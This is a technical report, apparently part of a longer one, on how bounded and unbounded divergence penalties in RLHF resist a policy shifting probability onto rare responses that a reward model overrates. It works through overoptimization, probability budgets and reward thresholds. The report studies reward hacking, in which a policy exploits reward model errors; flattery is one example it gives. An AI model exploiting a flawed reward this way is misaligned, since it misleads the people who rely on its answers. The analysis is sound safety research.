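# Bounded and unbounded divergence penalties: how strongly each resists moving probability onto rare responses

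## Reward training with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is widely used to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only estimates what people want, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the version they started with.

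The usual penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. There are many alternatives, and they behave very differently when training starts to favour an answer that the original model almost never gave. Some, such as total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, have an upper limit, while others, including KL and the chi-squared divergence, can grow indefinitely. Penalties without a limit are generally safer, but how fast a penalty grows matters more than whether it has a limit.

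### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the language model before reward training, and π is the policy being trained.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the standard set-up. The reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b at

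P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an equivalent process in which random noise is added to each reward and the response with the larger total is chosen. Training then searches for the reward function, usually a neural network, that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

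The weakness is that the reference policy generated the pairs, so they seldom include responses to which it gives low probability. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sampled 600 responses to each training prompt and paired them into 300 comparisons. Even with that many samples, a response to which the reference gives a probability of one in a thousand has a 55% chance of being absent, and a response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly be absent.

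A learned reward can fit well on average and still be very wrong on rare responses. Suppose its average squared error over the reference model's own responses is 0.01. A single response with probability 1 in 10,000 could account for all of that error if its reward were wrong by 10 points.

The reward model still scores text unlike anything in its training data, but it does so by extrapolating. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length itself, even well past the point where more words help. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

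### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, because the policy has moved to responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Gao and colleagues measured it by replacing human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

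For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Then

gold score = d · (a − b log d),

with constants a and b that they fitted to the runs. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. In their experiments a hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while b shrank as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore moved the peak further out, though it did not remove it.

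Gao and colleagues expect that the true score falls, instead of levelling off, mostly because the reward model fails on responses unlike its training data. They did not test this interpretation of the curves directly, but it fits the way preference data are collected. They also worked through the case where the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normal or very small, choosing responses by the learned reward selects partly for noise but still raises the true reward, so a fall requires a different kind of error.

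The problem remains without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so that the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality for methods of this type, and found that the same curve fitted the win rates. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

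Aouad and colleagues asked how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference may not exceed K. In their theoretical model, the gain grows like the square root of the smaller of log M and K, so more data helps only slowly. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, moving further from the reference brings no more true reward and risks overoptimization.

They tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score rises slowly with M. If the square-root law holds, doubling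 the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

Their proof also shows why unseen responses are a problem. Given the data, a response that appears in no comparison has exactly average expected quality, so moving probability onto it yields no expected gain in true reward, whatever score the learned reward gives it. The analysis assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. Real reward models can do better by generalising between similar responses, but this also leads them to make confident mistakes.

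### The objective and the density ratio

The penalty enters the training objective directly. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average learned reward under π) − β · D(π||π_ref),

and the full objective averages this over prompts. D is a divergence: zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, at least for every divergence considered here. The number β is the penalty weight. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it chase the learned reward. Some authors write the weight as 1/η, among them Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, so that a larger η means a weaker penalty.

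Gao and colleagues varied the weight on the usual KL penalty and found that it did not improve the true ("gold") score at a given distance from the reference model. The penalty made runs settle earlier, much like stopping them by hand. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also tested only one kind of divergence, so their results don't show whether a penalty of a different shape would do better.

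To compare shapes we need the density ratio,

u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

which is how many times likelier a response is under the trained policy than under the reference. A ratio of 1 means no change. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the density ratio of every response, and averages the results using the reference's probabilities:

D_f(π||π_ref) = average under π_ref of f(u).

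The function f is the generator of the divergence. Choosing a penalty from this family means choosing f.

Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference gives A probability 0.54, B 0.45 and C 0.01. Training moves 0.09 of probability from B to C, so that the new policy gives them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. The density ratios are 1, 0.8 and 10. For any generator the divergence is then

0.54 · f(1) + 0.45 · f(0.8) + 0.01 · f(10).

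The first term is zero because A has not changed. In the last term, C has a weight of only 0.01 because the average uses the reference's probabilities, so the penalty on C is substantial only if f(10) is large enough to offset that small weight.

### Six generators

The table lists the generators used from here on. All logarithms are natural. Reverse KL is KL(π||π_ref), the usual penalty in RLHF. Forward KL swaps the arguments, giving KL(π_ref||π). The last column gives the divergence in the three-response example.

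| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Slope f′(u) | Curvature at u = 1 | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u − u + 1 | log u | 1 | 0.150 |
| Forward KL | −log u + u − 1 | 1 − 1/u | 1 | 0.077 |
| Total variation | half the distance from u to 1 | −½ below 1, +½ above 1 | none (kink) | 0.090 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(u + 1)) | ½ | 0.048 |
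| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | 1 − 1/√u | ½ | 0.052 |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | 1 | 0.414 |

The table's formulas for the two KLs differ from the simpler ones that Wang and colleagues, for example, list, which are u log u for reverse KL and −log u for forward KL. The table's versions add a multiple of (u − 1), which does not change the divergence, as Sason and Verdú (2015) point out in *f-Divergence Inequalities*. The average of u under the reference is the sum of π_ref · (π/π_ref), which is the sum of π, which is 1. The average of (u − 1) is therefore zero for every policy.

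The extra term makes the formulas easier to read. With it, every generator has its minimum at u = 1, and all except total variation have slope zero there, so no response contributes a negative amount. With plain u log u, B contributes −0.080 in the example and C contributes 0.230. With the normalised version, B contributes 0.010 and C contributes 0.140. Both pairs add up to 0.150, but only the second divides the penalty sensibly between the responses.

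Factors of two matter more because they change the size of the penalty. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence, as the table does, while Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues leave it out. A weight of β = 0.1 without the half therefore gives the same penalty as β = 0.2 with it.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two. The version here adds the two KL divergences, whereas a common alternative adds half of each. Sason and Verdú use the sum, as does *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023). Sason and Verdú also define total variation without the factor of 1/2, and note that "squared Hellinger distance" usually refers to half the quantity in the table. *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* (2021) uses the same Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon generators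 as this report.

Go and colleagues first define an ideal target distribution and then train the policy to minimise its divergence from that target. For reverse KL, this is equivalent to training on reward with a penalty if the target is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). With that target and another divergence, the two procedures are generally not equivalent, so a finding that Jensen–Shannon works well for approaching a target does not show that it works well as a penalty.

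### What "the same β" means

Suppose someone trains one model with a reverse KL penalty and another with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, both at β = 0.1, and the second drifts further from the reference model. The shape of the penalty may explain part of the difference, but part comes from its scale, because the Jensen–Shannon penalty is weaker at the same β even for tiny changes.

Near u = 1, a smooth generator with zero slope there is approximately ½ · f″(1) · (u − 1)², where f″(1) is its curvature. For a policy close to the reference, the divergence is therefore about f″(1) times the chi-squared divergence in the table. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) makes the general observation that most f-divergences behave locally like chi-squared. Both KLs and chi-squared have curvature 1. Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger have curvature ½, so they need twice the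 β to resist small changes as strongly.

In the example, this works well for small moves. When C rises from 0.010 to 0.011, again at B's expense, reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared all come to about 0.00005. Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger come to about half that, so doubling their weight makes them roughly match the others.

Total variation cannot be matched in this way because its generator has a kink at u = 1. The kink makes its penalty proportional to the probability moved, however small the move. Here the penalty is 0.001, about twenty times the KL penalty. For the larger move in the table, it is smaller than the reverse KL penalty.

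Matching curvature is one fair way to compare penalties. A researcher could also tune β separately for each divergence, or compare policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model. But Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach similar results than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Curvature has the advantage that it depends only on the generator, so a researcher can fix it before training.

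Even with matched weights, the penalties differ far from the reference. Raising C's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 incurs a penalty of 0.077 under forward KL, 0.095 under Jensen–Shannon, 0.104 under squared Hellinger, 0.150 under reverse KL and 0.414 under chi-squared. The largest is more than five times the smallest, even though C is not a very rare response by the standards of a language model. When C's probability rose by only a tenth, the penalties were almost indistinguishable.

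Suppose the reward model scores C two points above B, when C is really two points worse. Moving 0.09 of probability from B to C raises the average learned reward by 0.18 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount. With β = 1, reverse KL subtracts 0.150, so the move still raises the objective. Jensen–Shannon at its matched weight of 2 subtracts only 0.095, so the move raises it more. Chi-squared subtracts 0.414, so a move of this size lowers the objective, though a smaller one might still raise it. The annotators cannot correct the mistake, since they hardly ever saw C.

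## What a penalty charges for probability moved onto rare responses

In the three-response example, the reference gave C a probability of one in a hundred. A reward model can also overrate responses that the reference produces once in a million samples, or once in a billion. A policy that favours them has density ratios in the millions, far from u = 1, where most of the penalties were similar. The penalty for such a shift depends on the generator's behaviour at extreme values of u, which two numbers describe.

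### The largest value a divergence can take

One number is f(0), the value of the generator when the policy has stopped giving a response altogether. The other is the slope at infinity, the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. Sason and Verdú give a general definition of an f-divergence in which each number has a clear role:

D_f = (contribution of the responses that both policies give)
+ f(0) · (reference probability of the responses that the policy has dropped)
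+ (slope at infinity) · (policy's probability on responses that the reference never gives).

The last line follows from the ordinary formula. A response with probability p under the policy and q under the reference contributes q · f(p/q), which equals p · f(u)/u with u = p/q. If p stays fixed while q shrinks to zero, u grows without limit and the contribution tends to p times the slope at infinity, so the slope is the limiting penalty per unit of probability placed on the response.

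Suppose the policy and the reference have no responses in common. All of the policy's probability is then on responses to which the reference assigns zero probability, and the divergence equals f(0) plus the slope of f at infinity. By Vajda's range-of-values theorem, no pair of policies can have a larger divergence. A divergence is therefore bounded exactly when f(0) and the slope at infinity are both finite.

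Binette (2018), in *A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, proves a slightly stronger result, and the idea is short. A convex generator with f(1) = 0 lies on or below the straight line (1 − u) · f(0) when u is less than 1, and on or below (u − 1) times the slope at infinity when u is greater than 1. Under the reference, the average shortfall of u below 1 and its average excess above 1 both equal the total variation between the policies. Averaging the two lines therefore gives

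D_f ≤ (total variation) · (f(0) + slope at infinity).

Total variation is never more than 1, and the theorem follows.

| Divergence | f(0) | Slope at infinity | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 1 | infinite | infinite |
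| Chi-squared | ½ | infinite | infinite |

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the same pairs for total variation and the two KLs. Their chi-squared omits the factor of 1/2, so its f(0) is 1. They note that swapping the two distributions swaps the two numbers, which is why the rows for forward and reverse KL contain the same numbers in opposite order.

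The slope at infinity and f(0) each depend on how the generator is normalised. Adding b(u − 1) to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged but raises the slope at infinity by b and lowers f(0) by b, so only their sum is fixed. For forward KL, the slope at infinity is 1 with the generator u − 1 − log u but 0 with −log u, which Wu and colleagues use.

Binette's inequality also limits how large a bounded penalty can be when the policy changes only modestly. If a policy differs from the reference by 0.1 in total variation, its Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.139 and its squared Hellinger divergence is at most 0.2, no matter how rare the responses that gained probability were. Reverse KL has no such limit. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence.

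If a penalty has an infinite slope at infinity, the policy cannot use any response that the reference gives zero probability. In work on optimisation under uncertainty, Bayraksan and Love use "popping" for a scenario with zero probability gaining some, and "suppressing" for a scenario losing all it had. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) reports that total variation allows both, while KL in its usual direction allows only suppressing. Language models rarely give a response exactly zero probability, though, because the output layer normally gives every possible token some probability. The case that usually matters is a reference probability that is tiny but positive.

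### The lowest price of favouring a rare set

Suppose a set of responses has total probability ε under the reference and δ under the policy. Many policies satisfy this condition, and some have larger penalties than others. We can find the smallest possible penalty using the convexity of f.

Within the set, the average density ratio under the reference is δ/ε. Because f is convex, the average of f(u) is at least f of the average u, so the set contributes at least ε · f(δ/ε). Outside the set the average ratio is (1 − δ)/(1 − ε), and the same argument applies. Together,

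lowest price = ε · f(δ/ε) + (1 − ε) · f((1 − δ)/(1 − ε)).

The penalty equals exactly this amount if the policy multiplies the probability of every response in the set by δ/ε and of every other response by (1 − δ)/(1 − ε). In the three-response example, all of C's extra probability came from B, and the reverse KL penalty was 0.150. It would have been 0.144 if the extra probability had come from A and B in proportion to their original probabilities.

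Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive the formula in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* from the data-processing inequality, the rule that merging outcomes into groups can't increase an f-divergence. Here the two groups are the outcomes in the set and the outcomes outside it. They also show that the formula is the best possible bound on the probability of a single event.

To see what happens as the set becomes rarer, hold δ fixed and let ε go to zero. The first term equals δ times f(u)/u at u = δ/ε, so it tends to δ times the slope at infinity. In the second term, 1 − ε tends to 1. The price therefore tends to

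δ · (slope at infinity) + f(1 − δ).

If the slope is finite, this limit is also finite for any δ below 1, so once the set is rare enough, making it a thousand times rarer adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the slope is infinite, the penalty keeps rising as the set gets rarer. The next table gives the lowest penalty for putting 10% of the policy's probability on a rare set.

| Divergence | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻⁹ | Limit as ε → 0 |
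|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.084 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Forward KL | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Reverse KL | 0.367 | 1.75 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 4.91 | 5,000,000 | infinite |

The top four rows are already near their limits when the set's probability is one in a thousand. Doubling the weight on Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger, to match the curvature of the others, raises their limits to about 0.14 and 0.21 but doesn't change the pattern.

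The penalties in the bottom two rows, reverse KL and chi-squared, both grow without limit as the set gets rarer, but chi-squared grows much faster. For large u, f(u)/u is about log u − 1 for reverse KL and about u/2 for chi-squared. Making the set a thousand times rarer adds 0.1 · log 1000, or about 0.69, to the reverse KL penalty, while it multiplies the chi-squared penalty by about a thousand. Over the million-fold drop in the table, the reverse KL penalty rises less than fivefold. For sets this rare, it is far closer to the total variation penalty than to the chi-squared penalty.

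Probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ occur in practice. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied more than 300 rare events in the outputs of two language models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The rarest had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹, which they checked with independent estimates.

Single responses can be far rarer than that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that a reward model scored highly. The best sequence had a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸² (a natural logarithm of about −1,340) under Llama 2-chat, their reference. They calculated that a policy giving this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaving like the reference, would have a reverse KL divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). The average reward would rise by less than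 0.03, so the KL penalty would outweigh the gain at any ordinary penalty weight. For the same policy, total variation and forward KL would each be about 0.01, while the chi-squared divergence would have more than 570 digits.

That sequence is an extreme case, but almost every long response has a minute probability, including the good ones. The same answer can usually be phrased in many ways, and a policy that shifts towards it can spread probability over all of them. The smallest possible penalty then depends on the total probability of those phrasings under the reference. If the reference gives flattering answers 1% of the time, a policy can favour flattery and incur only the penalty for ε = 0.01, even though any particular flattering answer might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. If the policy settles on one exact wording, the penalty is much larger under reverse KL and vastly larger under chi-squared.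 The increase is much smaller for penalties with a finite slope.

### Forward KL is unbounded but cheap on rare responses

Forward KL doesn't fit the division into bounded and unbounded penalties. Like reverse KL and chi-squared, it has no upper bound, but its penalty in the last table falls among those of the bounded divergences.

As the set's reference probability ε goes to zero, the forward KL penalty for giving the set probability δ tends to −log(1 − δ). The penalty is 0.69 when the policy gives the set half its probability and 4.6 when it gives the set 99%, whether ε is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The reverse KL penalty for the 99% shift is 20.5 when ε is one in a billion, and it grows as the set gets rarer.

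The infinite part of forward KL is f(0), which applies when the policy gives zero probability to responses that the reference can produce. Suppose the policy cuts the total probability of a set of responses from one half to one in a billion and scales up the rest. The forward KL penalty is then 9.7, and a deeper cut would raise it further. The reverse KL penalty is 0.69, and it would barely change if the probability of those responses fell to zero.

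A policy can exploit a rare, overrated response without abandoning any others. To free 10% of its probability, it can scale everything else down by a tenth, which leaves every ordinary response with a density ratio of about 0.9. The forward KL penalty for such ratios is small. Forward KL penalises forgetting severely, which a developer might want for other reasons, but it resists moving probability onto rare responses about as weakly as squared Hellinger does.

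The slope at infinity is therefore a better guide than the largest value to how strongly a divergence resists moving probability onto rare responses. A divergence is bounded only if both numbers in the range theorem are finite, so every bounded divergence has a finite slope, which caps its penalty for rare responses. An unbounded divergence can also have this cap, because f(0) may be infinite while the slope is finite.

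*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) divides divergences in the same way, by whether the limit of f(u)/u as u grows is finite. The limit is finite for forward KL (also called Burg entropy), total variation and Hellinger. It is infinite for reverse KL, chi-squared and Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two KLs and also has infinite f(0). Names vary between papers, and Liu and colleagues use "Reverse-KL" for the divergence called forward KL here.

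### How much probability a fixed budget permits

The penalty formula can also be used in reverse, to bound how much probability a policy with a given divergence can have put on a rare set. This matters for penalised training because the penalty itself limits the divergence. The reference has zero penalty, so the best policy's penalty is never larger than its gain in learned reward over the reference. If that gain is at most R, the divergence is at most R/β.

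For total variation, the price of giving the set probability δ is δ − ε whenever δ exceeds ε. Hence

δ ≤ ε + TV,

and a total variation of 0.1 permits about 10% on the set even if the reference almost never produces anything in it.

For reverse KL, expanding the logarithms splits the price into three parts. The main one is δ · log(1/ε). Another, (1 − δ) · log(1/(1 − ε)), is never negative. The remaining part is δ log δ + (1 − δ) log(1 − δ), which is never below −log 2. The divergence is therefore at least δ · log(1/ε) − log 2, and rearranging gives

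δ ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε).

Liu and colleagues prove a more general inequality with a free constant, and setting the constant to log(1/ε) leads to the same rule. The rule depends on the set's rarity only through this logarithm, which is just 20.7 for ε = 10⁻⁹. A KL divergence of 10 nats then permits the policy to put up to 52% of its probability on a set that the reference produces once in a billion samples. The rule is nearly tight here, since a policy that puts 51.6% on the set has a KL of about 10 nats. A KL that looks modest can therefore allow half of the policy's responses to be ones that nobody has seen the reference give.

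For chi-squared, the useful quantity is C^π, the average density ratio under the trained policy. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses it to describe how well the reference covers an optimal policy, and it serves more widely as a measure of data coverage. It is also the average of u² under the reference. Since δ is the average under the reference of u restricted to the set, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

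δ ≤ √(ε · C^π).

A chi-squared divergence of 10 makes C^π, the policy's average density ratio, equal to 21. The policy can then put at most 0.0145% of its probability on a set that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the reference model, compared with 52% for a reverse KL of 10. To put half its probability there, the policy would need a C^π of about 250 million.

The strictest rule comes from a hard cap, under which no response may become more than C times likelier than it was. Adding up the responses in the set gives

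δ ≤ C · ε.

The cap on single responses applies equally to every set of responses, because the largest probability ratio over all sets equals the largest over single outcomes (*Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, 2019). With C = 21, a set's probability can rise from 10⁻⁹ to at most 2.1 · 10⁻⁸. The cap also keeps the other divergences finite. For example, Binette's general formula implies that if no density ratio exceeds M, the chi-squared divergence is at most M/2 times the total variation.

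These rules differ most in how much they lower the limit on a set's probability as the set becomes rarer. If a set becomes a hundred times rarer, a hard cap permits a hundred times less probability on it, and the chi-squared rule permits ten times less. With a KL of 10 nats, the limit falls from 52% to 42% when the set's original probability falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹. With total variation, the limit stays almost the same.

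The next table solves the price formula exactly for a divergence of 1.

| Divergence of 1 | Most probability on a set with ε = 10⁻³ | Most probability on a set with ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 100% | 100% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88% | 88% |
| Squared Hellinger | 78% | 75% |
| Forward KL | 64% | 63% |
| Reverse KL | 22% | 5.9% |
| Chi-squared | 4.6% | 0.0045% |

A total variation budget of 1 doesn't restrict the policy, since the divergence can't exceed 1. Jensen–Shannon stops restricting the policy at a budget of 1.39, and squared Hellinger at 2. Matching curvature halves the budget for those two, which lowers their limits at a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ to 56% and 44%, respectively. Both limits are still several times what reverse KL permits.

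Suppose a policy with a divergence of 1 from the reference puts 10% of its probability on some set of responses. How rare that set can be depends on which divergence is used. With chi-squared, the set's reference probability must be at least about 1 in 220. With reverse KL, the minimum is about 1 in 570,000. The other four divergences have no minimum, because putting 10% on a set, however rare, requires a divergence of at most 0.105.

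Li proves more generally that if the slope at infinity is finite, then for any positive budget the policy can place a fixed amount of probability on an event, however rare the event is. The amount depends only on the generator and the budget.

Softening a hard cap can bring this problem back. Suppose the penalty is zero until a response is γ times as likely as before, and then grows in proportion to the excess, so that f(u) = max(u − γ, 0). Its slope at infinity is 1. Liu and colleagues show that δ is at most γ · ε plus the value of this divergence, so a budget of 0.1 again permits about 10% on a set, however rare the set is. A hard cap protects against rare responses because the penalty beyond it is infinite, and linear growth is not enough to do the same.

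A finite slope also makes the possible damage hard to measure by sampling. Li considers using samples from the reference to estimate the most probability that any policy within the budget could place on an event. If the event has a small probability p, a set of about 1/(2p) samples often contains no instance of it and looks just like samples from a reference that never produces the event. For that reference the right answer is zero, because Li considers only policies that use outcomes the reference can produce. For p = 10⁻⁹, no method can reliably tell the two cases apart with 500 million samples, and rarer events require more. Li shows that with an infinite slope, some fixed number of samples is enough for every reference, and that this number depends on the budget, the precision required and the growth of the generator, but not on the rarity of the event.

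## How much probability the best policy puts on one overrated response

A divergence budget only determines how far a policy could move. Penalised training keeps moving probability onto the overrated response as long as the extra learned reward exceeds the extra penalty, so where it stops depends on the rewards as well as the divergence.

Suppose the reward model makes a single mistake on a prompt. One response has probability ε under the reference and a learned reward of R, although it is no better than the rest. Every other response has a learned reward of 0. Wu and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, so R is just the gap between this response and the others.

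If the policy gives the rare response probability δ, the average learned reward is δR. The cheapest way to reach δ is to scale down all the other responses equally, so the best policy picks the δ that maximises

δR − β · [ε · f(δ/ε) + (1 − ε) · f((1 − δ)/(1 − ε))].

Dividing by β shows that R and β affect the result only through their ratio, R/β. A gap of 0.2 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 2 with β = 1. The calculation also applies to a set of responses that share the score R and have total probability ε. It describes the result of ideal training, which a real run may not reach if it never samples the response.

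### The condition for the best policy

At the best policy, no small shift of probability between two responses can raise the objective. Each unit of probability moved onto a response brings in its reward r and adds β · f′(u) to the penalty. The difference between the two must therefore be the same for every response, which gives

β · f′(u) = r − λ.

The constant λ is the same for all responses to a prompt and is chosen so that their probabilities add up to 1. Wang and colleagues prove this condition for generators whose slope is undefined or infinite at u = 0. For reverse KL, where f′(u) = log u, the condition gives the familiar result that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales.

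The condition can fail when a response's probability reaches zero, because it can't go any lower. This happens only if the slope at u = 0 is finite, as it is for total variation and chi-squared. Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger have a finite f(0), but their slopes fall without limit as u approaches zero, so the best policy always gives every response some probability.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) extends the formula to all strictly convex generators by setting the probability to zero wherever the condition would require a negative one. For chi-squared this gives

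u = 1 + (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative.

Under a chi-squared penalty, a modest reward gap can eliminate a common response. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) gives an example with two responses, each with a reference probability of 50%, and rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy always gives the first response, whereas under reverse KL it would still give the second about 5% of the time. Chi-squared strongly resists making rare responses common, but it lets the policy drop common ones more easily than reverse KL does.

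### Total variation moves everything or nothing

Total variation isn't strictly convex and has a kink at u = 1, so it needs a separate argument. Suppose a policy gives more than the reference probability to a response that doesn't have the highest reward. Moving the excess to the highest-reward response raises the average reward without increasing the total variation. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) uses this step to find the lowest average possible within a fixed distance of a distribution, and the same step works for the highest.

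When the distance is penalized instead of fixed, the best policy still adds probability only to the response with the highest reward. Moving one unit of probability there from another response increases the expected reward by the gap between their rewards and increases the penalty by β. The best policy therefore moves all of the other response's probability if the gap is larger than β, and none of it if the gap is smaller.

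In the test case, the overrated response therefore gets 100% of the probability when R is above β and stays at ε when R is below β, no matter how small ε is. If β exceeds the full range of rewards on a prompt, the best policy is the reference policy.

### The reward threshold

The smooth penalties with a finite slope s at infinity behave similarly. Since f is convex, f′(u) can approach s but never exceed it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* uses this to show that λ, the constant in the optimum condition, must be greater than the highest reward minus βs.

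Here the highest reward is R, so λ > R − βs. The ordinary responses have reward 0, so their density ratio satisfies f′(u) = −λ/β. When R is below βs, λ can be close to zero, and the ordinary responses can keep almost all their probability. When R is above βs, λ stays above a fixed positive number however small ε becomes, so the ordinary responses lose a fixed fraction of their probability to the overrated response.

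As ε goes to zero, the overrated response's density ratio grows without limit and its slope tends to s. The ordinary responses end up with a ratio of 1 − δ, so

f′(1 − δ) = s − R/β.

Solving this for each generator gives the limiting shares in the next table. The bound on λ comes from the paper, while the threshold argument and the table's formulas are derived here. The last two columns use ε = 10⁻⁹.

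| Penalty | Threshold for R | Limiting share above it | Share at R = 2β | R needed for half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | β | 1 | 100% | just over β |
| Jensen–Shannon | β log 2 ≈ 0.69β | 1 − 1/(e^(R/β) − 1) | 84% | 1.10β |
| Squared Hellinger | β | 1 − (β/R)² | 75% | 1.41β |
| Forward KL | β | 1 − β/R | 50% | 2β |
| Reverse KL | none | – | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 20.7β |
| Chi-squared | none | – | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 500,000,000β |

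For total variation the threshold is β, although its slope at infinity is only ½. Because of the kink, the slope for an ordinary response drops to −½ as soon as that response loses any probability, so the two slopes differ by 1.

Under forward KL, the response's probability rises abruptly as the overrating passes the threshold of β. An overrating of 0.9β raises a one-in-a-billion response to one in a hundred million, while an overrating of 1.1β raises it to 9%, about nine million times the probability at 0.9β.

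Doubling the weights on Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger matches their curvature to that of the other divergences and doubles their thresholds, to 1.39β and 2β. If the rare response is overrated by 2β, the best policy then gives it 42% of the probability under Jensen–Shannon. Under squared Hellinger, 2β is exactly the threshold and the response gets 0.16%, but at 3β it gets 56%.

The closest published result, from planning under uncertainty, is in Love and Bayraksan's *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*. They study a planner guarding against the worst distribution of costs within a fixed divergence of the observed one. Finding that distribution is the same kind of maximisation, with costs in place of rewards. They prove that when the slope at infinity is finite, an outcome absent from the data can gain probability only if its cost reaches a limit set by that slope,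 and only the highest-cost outcome can reach it.

In a test on a small electricity-planning problem with six scenarios, the worst distribution under forward KL put 63% of the probability on the most expensive scenario when that scenario was missing from the data.

Two extreme generators in the same paper show that an infinite penalty helps only if it applies to large increases in probability. The first caps every density ratio at C. For any positive R, the best policy then gives the overrated response a probability of Cε, or 100% if that is less. The second is infinite if any response loses more than a set fraction of its probability, say 30%, and zero otherwise. The best policy then takes 30% from every ordinary response and gives it all to the overrated response, however small R is. This second divergence can also be infinite, but its generator has a slope of zero at infinity.

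### Reverse KL and chi-squared

Both penalties with an infinite slope give exact formulas. For reverse KL,

δ = ε · e^(R/β) / (1 − ε + ε · e^(R/β)),

and for chi-squared, until the share reaches 100%,

δ = ε + ε · (1 − ε) · R/β.

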